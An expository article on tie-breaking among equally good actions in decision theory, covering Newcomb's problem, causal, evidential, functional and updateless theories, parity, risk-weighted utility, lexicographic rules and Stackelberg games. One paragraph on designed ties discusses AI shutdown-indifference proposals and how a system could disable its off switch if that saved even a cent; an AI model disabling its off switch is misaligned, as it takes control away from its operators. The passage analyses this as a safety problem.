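# Tie-breaking among equally good actions in decision theory: ratifiability and its alternatives

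## What is a tie between actions, and when does it matter how it is broken?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) should choose between actions when it is unsure what will come of them. Its orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility, which means scoring each available action by the average value of its possible results and taking one with the highest score. When two or more actions share the highest score, they are tied, and the rule permits any of them. Usually it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. A shopper, for example, loses nothing by taking either of two identical tins. But in some decisions, how an agent breaks a tie changes what it or somebody else receives. Such decisions arise where agents predict, copy or design one another.

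### Options, states and expected utility

A decision problem consists of options (the actions open to the agent), states (ways the world might be that are outside the agent's control) and the outcome of each option in each state. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it values that outcome, and each state a credence, which is its degree of belief in that state expressed as a probability. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by the credences of the corresponding states.

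Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, with credence 0.5 that it is seaworthy. Living aboard has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home. If living on an unseaworthy boat had utility 0 instead of 20, the boat's expected utility would be 100, and the two options would tie. The person could then rationally choose either. The philosopher Brad Armendt includes ties in his statement of the rule: a rational agent takes the best-scoring action or, if several tie for best, any one of them.

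Ties of this kind require a utility scale that measures distances as well as order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares two pairs of equally likely prospects, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers record only an order of preference, replacing the 5 with a 10 is allowed and puts the second pair ahead, while replacing it with a 6 makes the pairs tie. Whether they tie would then depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Preferences over lotteries fix the usual scale up to multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, and these changes preserve ties.

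### Newcomb's problem and the two standard formulas

Whether two options tie also depends on which credences go into the average, and here decision theorists disagree. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by what it would bring about. Let each K be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present action. David Lewis, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, called these dependency hypotheses. Write P(K) for the agent's credence in K and u(A, K) for the utility of doing A if K is true. Then the causal expected utility of A is

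U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), summed over every K.

Other causal theorists start from conditionals such as "if I did A, the outcome would be O". Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that those versions give the same values as Lewis's, given some assumptions about which conditionals have definite answers.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by how good the agent would expect the world to be, given that it chose that option. The credence in K becomes a credence conditional on the action:

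V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(A, K), summed over every K.

In everyday cases an action is evidence only for what it causes, and the formulas agree. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

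| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, and let utility equal dollars. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the choice cannot change its contents, and p is the same for both options. Taking one box has a causal expected utility of 1,000,000p, and taking both has 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is higher by 1,000 whatever p is. For the evidential calculation, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes that the agent is 95% confident in the prediction. Taking one box then has the higher value, at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, compared with 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for taking both.

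Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers note that people who took only one box nearly always got $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the million was already in the box, so those people would have gotten $1,000 more by taking both. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether that box was full or empty. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), concluded from such cases that a theory of rational decision has to draw causal distinctions.

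Whether two actions are tied depends on the decision theory. If the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem is lowered from 95% to 50.05%, the two options have the same evidential value, $500,500. A follower of EDT may then choose either, but under CDT the options still differ by $1,000, so they are not tied.

Tie-breaking can also cause a technical problem for EDT, because a probability conditional on an action A is undefined when A has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of its world gives probability zero to every action it will not take. An agent certain that it breaks ties alphabetically could have this problem. If it is sure to take the earlier of two options, the later one has no defined evidential value, so the agent cannot establish that the two were tied. Making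 the agent artificially uncertain about its own action helps in part, but Soares and Fallenstein find this remedy unsatisfactory.

### Programs, games and policies

Two newer theories grew out of work on artificial agents, whose code other parties can copy or read. One is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A follower of FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and looks for the output that would have the best results, taking into account every place where someone runs or predicts that function. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Two CDT agents defect, because neither can influence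 the other and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. Two FDT agents cooperate, because each asks what their shared reasoning should conclude.

EDT agents cooperate too, but EDT and FDT can disagree. Suppose that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. By Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The lesion does not compute or model the agent's decision, however, so an FDT agent treats the risk of cancer as the same either way and smokes. But FDT lacks a complete method for computing its scores. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such an impossible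 supposition. Without a way to compute these probabilities, one cannot establish whether two outputs tie.

The vocabulary for several agents choosing at once comes from game theory. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet but can't contact each other, and each can go to the bridge or to the square. Meeting at the bridge is worth 1 to each, meeting at the square is worth 2 to each, and missing each other is worth 0. A pure strategy is one definite action, such as going to the bridge. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, such as 2/3 to going to the bridge and 1/3 to going to the square. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Both going to the square is a Nash equilibrium. Both going to the bridge is worse for both, but it is also a Nash equilibrium, because whoever left the bridge alone would meet nobody.

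The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player uses the mixed strategy just given. If Ben goes to the bridge with probability 2/3, Ann can expect 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from the bridge and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from the square, so her options tie. They must tie if she is to mix them, because a player who does better with one pure strategy than with another has no reason to give the worse one any probability.

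A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. If Ann will see a forecast of either rain or sun before she sets off, "bridge if rain, square if sun" is one of her four policies. With four possible observations and the same two actions, she would have sixteen.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in online posts, tells an agent to maximize expected utility as it would have judged it before making any observation. The essay *UDT1.01* includes the following example among its standard cases. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10, and on heads it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on tails. An agent that has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. But judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 more than refusing, so the UDT agent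 pays.

In its original form, UDT1.0, the agent selects only its action in the situation at hand. *UDT1.01* compares this to a game in which the players are the same agent in different situations, all with the same utilities. Like Ann and Ben's game at the bridge, such a game can have an equilibrium that is not the best one, and an agent that adjusts one move at a time can get stuck there. UDT1.1 compares whole policies instead. In McAllister's formal statement (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the program computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the mapping f* with the highest, and returns f*(X) on input X. This definition assumes that only one mapping has the highest expected utility. If several tie, it does not specify which of them is f*, so it does not fully determine what the program does.

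### Exact ties and the sweetening test

A tie is different from a choice between options that are hard to compare, though people often call such a choice a toss-up. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. If U(A) = U(B), then A with any bonus, however small, is better than B. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Schoenfield (2014) reports in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, contrasts money with drinks. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either side makes that side better. A cup of tea may taste no better and no worse than a cup of coffee, but a little sugar that improves the tea need not make it better than the coffee. Chang describes the tea and the coffee as on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

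Modeling parity requires more than one number per option. A common model uses a set of value functions and counts one thing as better than another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives tea 10 and coffee 8, and another gives tea 8 and coffee 10. Adding sugar raises the tea's value by 1 on each function. The first function then gives tea 11 and coffee 8, and the second gives tea 9 and coffee 10, so they still rank the drinks in opposite orders and the drinks remain on a par. No single utility function can reproduce this pattern, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

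The test is better at ruling out ties than at identifying which relation holds instead. Someone who still cannot rank two careers after one salary rises slightly may not know which is better, or "better" may be too vague to apply. Chang argues that in some cases the comparison is determinate and parity is the only remaining description, while other philosophers doubt that parity exists. Economists who define preference as whatever a person is disposed to choose have no room for incomparability, since the person will always choose something.

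A case of Schoenfield's raises the question of whether decision theory should treat parity like a tie. A donor can fund meals for homeless people or an arts programme in a poor school, and the two outcomes are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which and gives each arrangement a credence of 0.5. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Every value function in the set gives going east the higher expected value, because each assigns some value to the lift. But Schoenfield holds that the donor may go west. Wherever the offices are, the lift adds too little value to make one charity better than the other, so the donor is certain that going east would not produce a better outcome than going west. Requiring the donor to go east would therefore put expected value ahead of the actual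 value it is supposed to track.

If the two charities had been exactly equal, the lift would certainly have made east better, and there would be no dispute. A defender of the value-function model can still reject Schoenfield's principle and insist on the lift. But although small advantages can safely settle ties, anyone who also uses them to settle hard comparisons is taking a side in that dispute.

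### Picking and choosing

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, gives the standard account of what people do in a tie. It defines choosing as selecting an option for a reason, and picking as selecting one while strictly indifferent between the alternatives. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket, and observes that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose in such cases.

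The classic puzzle about picking is Buridan's ass, an animal midway between two equal piles of hay that starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The puzzle is named in mockery of the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who held that when two courses seem equally good, the will can only suspend judgement until circumstances change. Expected utility theory resolves part of the puzzle. If eating from either pile has a utility of 10 and starving has a utility of 0, the piles tie, but both are better than hesitating, so the ass has an excellent reason to eat from one of them. It has no reason to choose a particular pile, but the theory does not require such a reason.

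When either option would do, the animal still needs some way to settle on one. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from following a hunch, acting on brute desire and holding a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The philosopher and social scientist Otto Neurath preferred the lottery. In a 1913 paper, discussed in Stoeltzner's *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (2001), he argued that when several courses are equally rational, the honest rationalist admits it and tosses a coin, since searching for a further reason wastes resources and invites self-deception. Using a coin still involves some picking, because somebody must first assign heads to one of the options. A computer program cannot improvise, so its code must contain some way of getting from two equal scores to one action, even if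 the programmer never thought about it.

### When the rule changes the payoff

For most ties, it doesn't matter how the tie is broken. Suppose the tied options A₁, A₂, … all have expected utility U*, and a tie-breaking rule takes option Aᵢ with probability rᵢ. The expected utility of following the rule is Σ rᵢ × U*, which equals U* because the probabilities sum to one. Always taking the first option therefore has the same expected utility as tossing a coin. The results may still differ. The sailor who breaks the tie in favour of the boat ends the year with 200 or 0, while the one who stays at home ends it with 100 for certain. But if the utilities already reflect the sailor's feelings about risk, this difference gives no reason for regret.

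Exact ties are rare among unrelated options with haphazard values, since the slightest change in any utility destroys them. But identical goods tie because they are identical, and the options that a player mixes in equilibrium must tie. Engineers can also build a tie into a machine on purpose.

The calculation rests on an assumption, namely that which option the rule takes has nothing to do with which state is actual. Without it, the average payoff is

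Σ P(K) × Σ r(Aᵢ given K) × u(Aᵢ, K),

where the outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the tied options. This reduces to U* if the selection probabilities r are the same in every state, and it need not do so otherwise. The assumption can fail because the choice is evidence about the agent's situation, or because another agent or a copy has to match or predict the choice. Even where it holds, the tie-breaking rule can matter to someone else, when a designer has created the tie and relies on what follows.

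In an invented case where the choice is evidence, half the population carries a certain gene. Pill A cures only carriers, pill B cures only non-carriers, and a cure is worth 10. An agent who does not know whether she is a carrier gives each pill an expected utility of 5. The gene also influences impulsive choices, so that 90% of carriers who pick on impulse take A and 90% of non-carriers take B. Picking on impulse therefore cures 90% of people, for an average payoff of 9, while flipping a fair coin cures half and averages 5. If the gene instead led 90% of each group to the wrong pill, impulse would average 1, well below the coin's 5. The agent's causal expected utilities for the two pills are equal in both versions, but they become unequal once she learns which pill she has picked on impulse. Ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best to an agent who knows she has made it,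 is meant to account for this change.

When two agents need to make matching choices, the outcome depends on how both of them break ties. Suppose that Ann and Ben now value a meeting at 1 wherever it happens. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place, both places have an expected utility of 0.5. If both toss coins, they will meet half the time, but if both go to whichever place comes first in the alphabet, they will always meet at the bridge. Copies of a single program often share a tie-breaking rule without having agreed on one, which can help them if the task rewards doing the same thing and hurt them if it doesn't.

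A predictor can make the tie-breaking rule matter even when nobody is trying to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent always takes the action that comes first in the alphabet. This is absurd as a complete theory, though its followers would do well under a predictor that rewarded only them. Alphabetical order is a reasonable way to break ties, but a predictor could make it profitable or ruinous by rewarding or punishing agents who use it. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor imposes a milder penalty of this sort by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

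When a tie is designed, the agent may lose nothing whichever action it picks. Some proposals for keeping AI systems under control would give a system the same utility whether its operators shut it down or let it run, so that it has no motive to disable the off switch. But then it has no motive to leave the switch alone either. If disabling it and leaving it alone both score 10, the system's utilities permit either action, though one of them may be a disaster for the operators. Their safety then depends on how the system breaks the tie. It also depends on the tie being exact, because by the sweetening test, if disabling the switch saved even one cent, the system would disable it.

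## Which general rules break ties, and what does each assume?

When several options share the highest expected utility, a tie-breaking rule has to use something else. It can use the options' names, chance, a further value, states of the world that the agent gave no weight, or someone else's interests.

### A fixed order over the options

The simplest rule ranks the options in advance and takes whichever tied option comes first. Alphabetical order works this way, and so does a computer program that scans a list and keeps the first option with the highest score. The rule takes little computation, it gives the same answer every time, and other people can predict that answer.

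Breaking ties by a fixed order assumes that the options' labels don't change. Suppose a diner likes soup and pie equally and breaks ties alphabetically, so she orders pie. If the restaurant renames the soup "broth", she orders broth, although nothing she cares about has changed. Breaking ties by position on the menu is worse, because reprinting the menu in another order can change her choice. Whoever writes the menu can therefore steer her towards the dish that earns the restaurant more, and she has no reason to object because she likes both equally. The order must also have a first member among the tied options. If every number strictly between 0 and 1 is tied, "take the smallest" selects nothing, because there is no smallest number in that range.

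Where the labels are stable, the rule makes choices consistent. A diner who takes pie from a menu of pie, soup and salad will still take pie when the salad runs out, whereas a diner who picks afresh each time might switch to soup. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, proposes a related principle, Agenda Invariance: the order in which an agent works through a menu should not affect what it is rational to choose. An expected utility maximiser satisfies it, because starting at the bottom of the menu might change which of the tied dishes she takes, but not which dishes she can rationally take or how good they are.

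### Tossing a coin

Tossing a coin treats the tied options alike, and expected utility theory always permits it when the toss is independent of everything else that matters. This is because the theory assumes Independence, the axiom that if an agent is indifferent between x and y, replacing one with the other in any lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. A coin toss between x and y is therefore as good as a coin toss between y and y, which is just y.

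Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives up Independence in order to allow for caution. It starts from the worst outcome an option could have and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For an option with a worse outcome of utility u₁ and a better one of utility u₂, which has probability p, the score is

REU = u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁).

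If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², which shrinks every improvement that is less than certain.

Take such an agent and offer her either an even chance of 100 or 0, or a sure 25. The gamble scores 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the two options tie. Now let a fair coin decide between them. She ends up with 0 with probability 1/4, 25 with probability 1/2 and 100 with probability 1/4. She has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 25 and a 1/4 chance of getting the further 75, so the score is

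0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 14.0625 + 4.6875 = 18.75.

Under the theory, she may take either the gamble or the money, but she may not toss a coin to choose between them, because tossing the coin scores 6.25 less than either.

The gamble and the sure 25 differ in expected utility, but the same trouble arises without that difference, as Doody's own example shows. A horse called Easy Street has a 1/4 chance of winning. Bet f pays 4 if she wins and 2 if she loses, and bet g pays 1 if she wins and 3 if she loses. Both have an expected utility of 2.5, and with r(p) = p² both have a risk-weighted score of 2.125. Tossing a coin to choose between them scores only 2.03125.

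Doody argues that this drop does not reflect any greater risk. The bets and the coin toss all have the same variance, 0.75. Buchak defines risk aversion in terms of mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a distribution to its ends while keeping the average. Such a spread would have raised the variance, so the toss is not a mean-preserving spread of either bet. The coin toss does have a wider range of outcomes, from 1 to 4, but range does not depend on how likely the extremes are. A defender of Buchak can reply that her theory was never meant to track one of these measures, since it depends on the whole shape of a distribution. That reply is fair, but the theory still rules out tossing a coin.

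The ban matters even to an agent who has no coin to flip, because she may not know which tied option she will pick. Doody imagines a risk-avoidant agent, Reu, whose utility equals the dollar amount she receives. She faces two doors. Door 1 offers a choice between bet f, bet g and a sure $2.125, all of which she values equally. Door 2 offers only $2.0625. She prefers every option behind Door 1 to the prize behind Door 2, so it seems she should open Door 1. Doody calls the principle behind this reasoning Menu Superiority. But if Reu thinks she is equally likely to pick each of the three options, she values opening Door 1 at only $2 and should open Door 2.

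She could instead make a series of two-way choices. In an elimination, she first decides whether to take one prize or discard it and choose between the other two. If she considers f first, she takes it, because discarding it leaves her unsure whether she will end up with g or the cash, and that prospect scores about 1.98. By the same reasoning, she takes g if she considers it first, and likewise the cash. In a tournament, she compares two prizes, then compares the winner with the third. The method she expects to use then determines which door to open.

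| How Reu expects to pick | Value of Door 1 | Better door |
|---|---|---|
| One prize at random | 2.000 | Door 2 |
| Tournament with a bye for g | 2.031 | Door 2 |
| Tournament with a bye for f or for the cash | 2.078 | Door 1 |
| Elimination in an order she already knows | 2.125 | Door 1 |

Doody considers several responses to this problem. One is to treat each order as a different decision problem, so the answers need not agree. He replies that the orders are only ways for Reu to arrange her own deliberation about the same three prizes. Another is to let her be uncertain about which method she will use, how she will choose a method, and so on until a stable value appears. But elimination scores highest, so she should expect to use it, and its three possible orders tie. Choosing between them raises the original problem again one level higher. A defender might also accept that rationality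 sometimes gives no answer. Doody regards this as a last resort, since the situation can arise whenever an agent is indifferent between risky gambles.

The remaining reply is resolute choice, on which an agent chooses the best complete plan at the outset and carries it out even if she later prefers to depart from it. Doody answers with Johanna Thoma's argument that a risk-weighted agent who chooses this way will approximately follow the recommendations of expected utility theory. The risk-weighted theory would survive, but it would differ little from expected utility theory.

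Doody's case against Buchak's theory is strongest when the agent cannot predict her own choice. He claims only that it is reasonable for Reu to spread her credence evenly over the prizes, not that she must. If she knows that she always takes the first prize in alphabetical order, her value for Door 1 is 2.125 and the puzzle about the doors disappears. But Buchak's theory does not remove the puzzle by itself, since it needs the fixed order to do so.

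Tossing a coin between two options can also be worth more than either option if the agent averages over the toss before accounting for risk. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, models players who first average over their own randomising within each state of the environment, then apply their attitude to risk to the variation that remains between states. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two bets, one paying 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, the other the reverse. One of the risk measures Sinha uses is the mean payoff minus the expected shortfall below it, so each bet is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An even mixture averages 0.5 in both states, so it has no shortfall and is worth 0.5. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² also values each bet at 0.25, but it values the mixture at 0.25 too, since the final payoff is still 1 or 0 with equal chances. Averaging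 first suits an agent who will act many times before the state changes, because the tosses then even out. For a single choice, it counts protection from risk that the agent will not get.

### A second value, consulted only in ties

Instead of leaving the matter to chance, an agent can consult something else it cares about. A hospital might choose the treatment that it expects to save the most lives and, if two treatments tie, the cheaper one. Economists call a preference of this kind lexicographic, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. If A has the pair of values (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then A ranks above B if

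a₁ > b₁, or a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

Under a lexicographic rule, no amount of the second value can make up for the slightest loss of the first. If a hospital ranks treatments by lives saved and then by cost, a treatment expected to save 100.0001 lives beats one expected to save 100 at a tenth of the cost. A hospital that finds this absurd does not have a lexicographic preference and should give cost some weight in its utility function from the start. The rule therefore suits only considerations that matter a little, but less than any difference in the main value, and there may not be many of those.

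When utilities vary continuously, the second value will almost never be needed to break a tie. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove a version of this for games in *Pure or Unstable*. If one player's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one that player has a single best reply to each pure strategy of the other player. This is because two replies can tie only if two separately drawn numbers are equal, and the second number has probability zero of exactly matching the first.

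An agent can make ties more common by rounding. Two scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 will match about 1% of the time if they are rounded to the nearest hundredth. But rounding creates arbitrary boundaries. If scores are rounded to whole numbers, 10.6 ties with 11.4 but not with 10.4, which is closer.

If a rule treats any two scores within a fixed distance of each other as tied, and uses a second value to break ties, the agent's choices can be circular. Suppose the distance is 1, A, B and C score 10, 10.6 and 11.2, and the second value favours A over B and B over C. The agent chooses A over B and B over C, because those pairs count as tied. But C beats A by 1.2, so it chooses C over A. A trader could then charge it a small fee for each exchange on the way round. Counting only equal scores as tied avoids the circle, but the second value then has no effect except where something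 has forced the scores to be equal.

### Weak dominance and unlikely mistakes

Suppose two insurance policies cost the same and give the same cover, except that one also pays for damage by meteorites. If a buyer gives a meteorite strike a credence of exactly zero, the policies tie for her. But the wider policy weakly dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It seems foolish not to take it. Weak dominance breaks the tie by applying the buyer's existing utilities to a state that her credences had removed from the calculation, so it needs no second value.

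The rule depends on which states the buyer lists. If she adds another state with credence zero, in which only the wider policy's insurer goes bankrupt, neither policy dominates the other and the tie returns.

Decision theorists call a preference admissible if it never favours a weakly dominated option. Giving every state positive credence secures admissibility, because a weakly dominated option then never ties with the option that dominates it. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, object that this rules out too much. For example, a player in a pure-strategy equilibrium is certain what the other player will do, and so gives the other player's alternative actions zero credence.

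Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel replace the single set of credences with an ordered list, p₁, p₂ and so on, which they call a lexicographic probability system. The agent compares options by their expected utility under p₁, turns to p₂ if those are equal, and continues down the list. A state with probability zero under p₁ but positive probability under p₂ is infinitely less likely than one with positive probability under p₁, but the agent has not ruled it out. They show that the agent's preferences are admissible if every state has positive probability somewhere on the list.

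Their example is a bet on a die. Under p₁, the die lands on each of its six faces with probability 1/6. Under p₂, it comes to rest on each of its twelve edges with probability 1/12. Bet x pays $v if the die lands on face 1. Bet y pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. Under p₁, x is better if v > 1 and y is better if v < 1. At v = 1 the bets tie under p₁, but under p₂ y has an expected payoff of $1 and x has an expected payoff of $0, so the agent takes y, and no value of v makes her indifferent. The die's corners have probability zero under both p₁ and p₂, so she would need a third level to account for them.

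In games, the states that a player ignores are often actions that nobody expects. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, wanted to exclude equilibria that rely on unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. He supposed that each player may slip and take any available action with some small probability, an idea now known as the trembling hand. An equilibrium is perfect if each player's strategy remains a best reply along some sequence of slip probabilities that shrink towards zero. A weakly dominated strategy fails this test because slips give positive probability to the actions against which it does worse than the strategy that dominates it.

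The idea breaks many ties, but the outcome can depend on an assumption about which slips are more likely. The following game comes from the companion paper, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
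| M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies: T with L, M with C, and B with R. The pair of T and L is not perfect, because M weakly dominates T and C weakly dominates L. Now suppose the row player expects C. Both M and B pay 2, and neither dominates the other. Let the column player slip to L with probability ε and to R with probability δ. Then

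M is worth 2 − ε, and B is worth 2 − 2ε + δ.

B is better by δ − ε, so the row player should choose B if a slip to R is more likely and M if a slip to L is more likely, however small the two probabilities are. Both M with C and B with R are perfect, but under different assumptions about slips.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds the assumption that a worse mistake is infinitely less likely than a milder one. If the column player expects M, R and C each give that player 2, while L gives only 1. L is the worse mistake, so the row player should worry about R and choose B. The pair of M and C therefore fails, and only B with R is proper. Blume and colleagues express the same requirement by having each player's lexicographic beliefs respect the other's preferences. The assumption is plausible for a player who takes care in proportion to what is at stake, but much less so for one whose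 slips are mechanical. If L and C are adjacent buttons and R is across the room, a slip from C is more likely to land on L than on R, however bad L is.

In two-player games written as a table, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that perfection does not guarantee this when applied to a game tree, because each player also guards against their own later mistakes and can therefore end up choosing a dominated plan. Admissibility is also in tension with the assumption that other players are rational, as *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption* explains. To use weak dominance, a player has to treat every action of an opponent as possible, but to reason that the opponent is rational, the player has to rule some of those actions out. Lexicographic beliefs offer a compromise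 by treating irrational actions as possible but placing them at a lower level.

### In favour of another party or an earlier plan

An agent that is indifferent between two options can choose according to someone else's preferences. Game theorists study this rule in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a pure or mixed strategy and a follower observes the commitment and plays a best reply. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a follower with several best replies chooses the one that is best for the leader, and in a weak one, the follower chooses the one that is worst for the leader.

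Suppose a bus company announces how often it will inspect tickets, and a passenger either buys a ticket for 2 or rides without one and pays a fine of 10 if caught. If the company inspects with probability p, riding without a ticket costs the passenger 10p on average, so the two options tie at p = 0.2. The company receives the fare, but any fine goes to the state, and each inspection costs the company 1. At p = 0.2, the company gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 on average if the passenger buys a ticket and −0.2 if the passenger doesn't.

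In the strong equilibrium, the company inspects exactly 20% of the time and the passenger buys a ticket. If ties are broken against the company, it should inspect slightly more often. At p = 0.201, riding free costs 2.01, so the passenger strictly prefers to pay and the company gets 1.799. At p = 0.2001, it would get 1.7999. Any inspection rate above 20% makes the passenger pay, but none is best, because a slightly lower rate still above 20% would be better. A weak equilibrium may therefore not exist, while a strong one always does in finite games. Sinha extends both findings to players with the risk attitudes described above.

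The example also shows why a leader may expect the favourable answer without trusting the follower's goodwill. The leader can give up a tiny amount to turn the follower's indifference into a preference. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that this works in almost all finite games of this kind. As Bulinski and colleagues state the result, a leader facing the worst tie-breaking can still choose a commitment that brings its payoff as close as it likes to what it would get in the strong equilibrium.

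The exceptions arise where the leader has no suitable incentive to offer. Suppose going left always gives the follower 1, while going right gives 1 if the leader plays Down and 0 if the leader plays Up. The leader gets 2 for Down and right, 1 for Down and left, 4 for Up and right, and 0 for Up and left. These payoffs fit a pattern that Bulinski and colleagues use for another purpose. If the leader plays Down, the follower is indifferent and the leader gets 2 or 1. Any chance of Up gives the follower a reason to go left, which is worse for the leader. Paying the follower a cent to go right would break the tie, but only if the rules allow such a payment.

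The same problem arises in security games, where a defender allocates patrols and an attacker picks a target. If every patrol that covers a museum also covers the library next door, the defender may be unable to break the attacker's indifference between the two by changing the patrols. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) analyses when a tiny change in the defender's strategy can make the attacker respond in the defender's favour. If the change can only narrow the attacker's choice to a group of targets, a cautious defender should assume the attack in that group that would hurt it most.

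Sinha gives a case in which the leader wants the follower to mix. The leader's payoff depends on the state, and an even mixture by the follower hedges it, as in the two bets above, raising its value to the leader from 0.25 to 0.5. The follower is willing to mix evenly at exactly one commitment. On either side of that commitment, the follower strictly prefers one action and plays it for certain, so no small adjustment brings the leader close to 0.5. Sinha identifies conditions on the follower's risk attitude and payoffs that rule out such cases.

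Even where the small incentive works, relying on a very small one is risky. Bulinski and colleagues prove that in almost all games the leader's best commitment in the strong sense is either a pure strategy to which the follower has one best reply, or a mixed strategy at which the follower has another best reply that would leave the leader worse off. Although random utilities almost never produce ties, ties are therefore normal when a leader optimises, because the leader pushes the follower to the point of indifference. The leader's loss from the wrong reply is also seldom negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly at random from −W to W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the loss is at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W. For the bus company the loss is 2, the whole fare. At an inspection rate of 20.1%, a passenger who slightly misjudges the odds may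 ride free. A rate of 25% is much safer, because free riding then costs 0.5 more than a ticket, and it reduces the company's payoff only from 1.8 to 1.75.

Breaking ties in the leader's favor costs the follower nothing at the moment of choice, but it can affect what the leader offers. Suppose the leader proposes how to divide $10 in whole dollars, and both get nothing if the follower refuses. A follower who cares only about money is indifferent to an offer of $0. The leader offers $0 if it knows that the follower accepts in such ties, but has to offer $1 if it knows that the follower refuses. Refusing therefore gains the follower the smallest amount the leader can add to an offer, which is $1 here and would be one cent if the money were divided in cents.

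An agent can also break ties in favour of its earlier plan. This assumes that it remembers the plan and that the plan still points to one of the tied options. The rule also helps when options are on a par, where the sweetening test fails. Someone who holds a cup of sweetened tea may exchange it for coffee, and then the coffee for plain tea, without ever accepting something she ranks lower than what she holds. She ends up with a worse drink than she started with, and keeping to her original plan would have prevented this.

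Keeping to her plans in ties would also lead Doody's Reu to open the right door. If she plans in the hallway to open Door 1 and take bet f, she can value Door 1 at 2.125 and open it. She need not be resolute in the demanding sense, because at the table she is indifferent between the prizes and gives up nothing by taking f. But if she later prefers, even slightly, to depart from her plan, the options are no longer tied, and a tie-breaking rule cannot settle whether she should keep to it.

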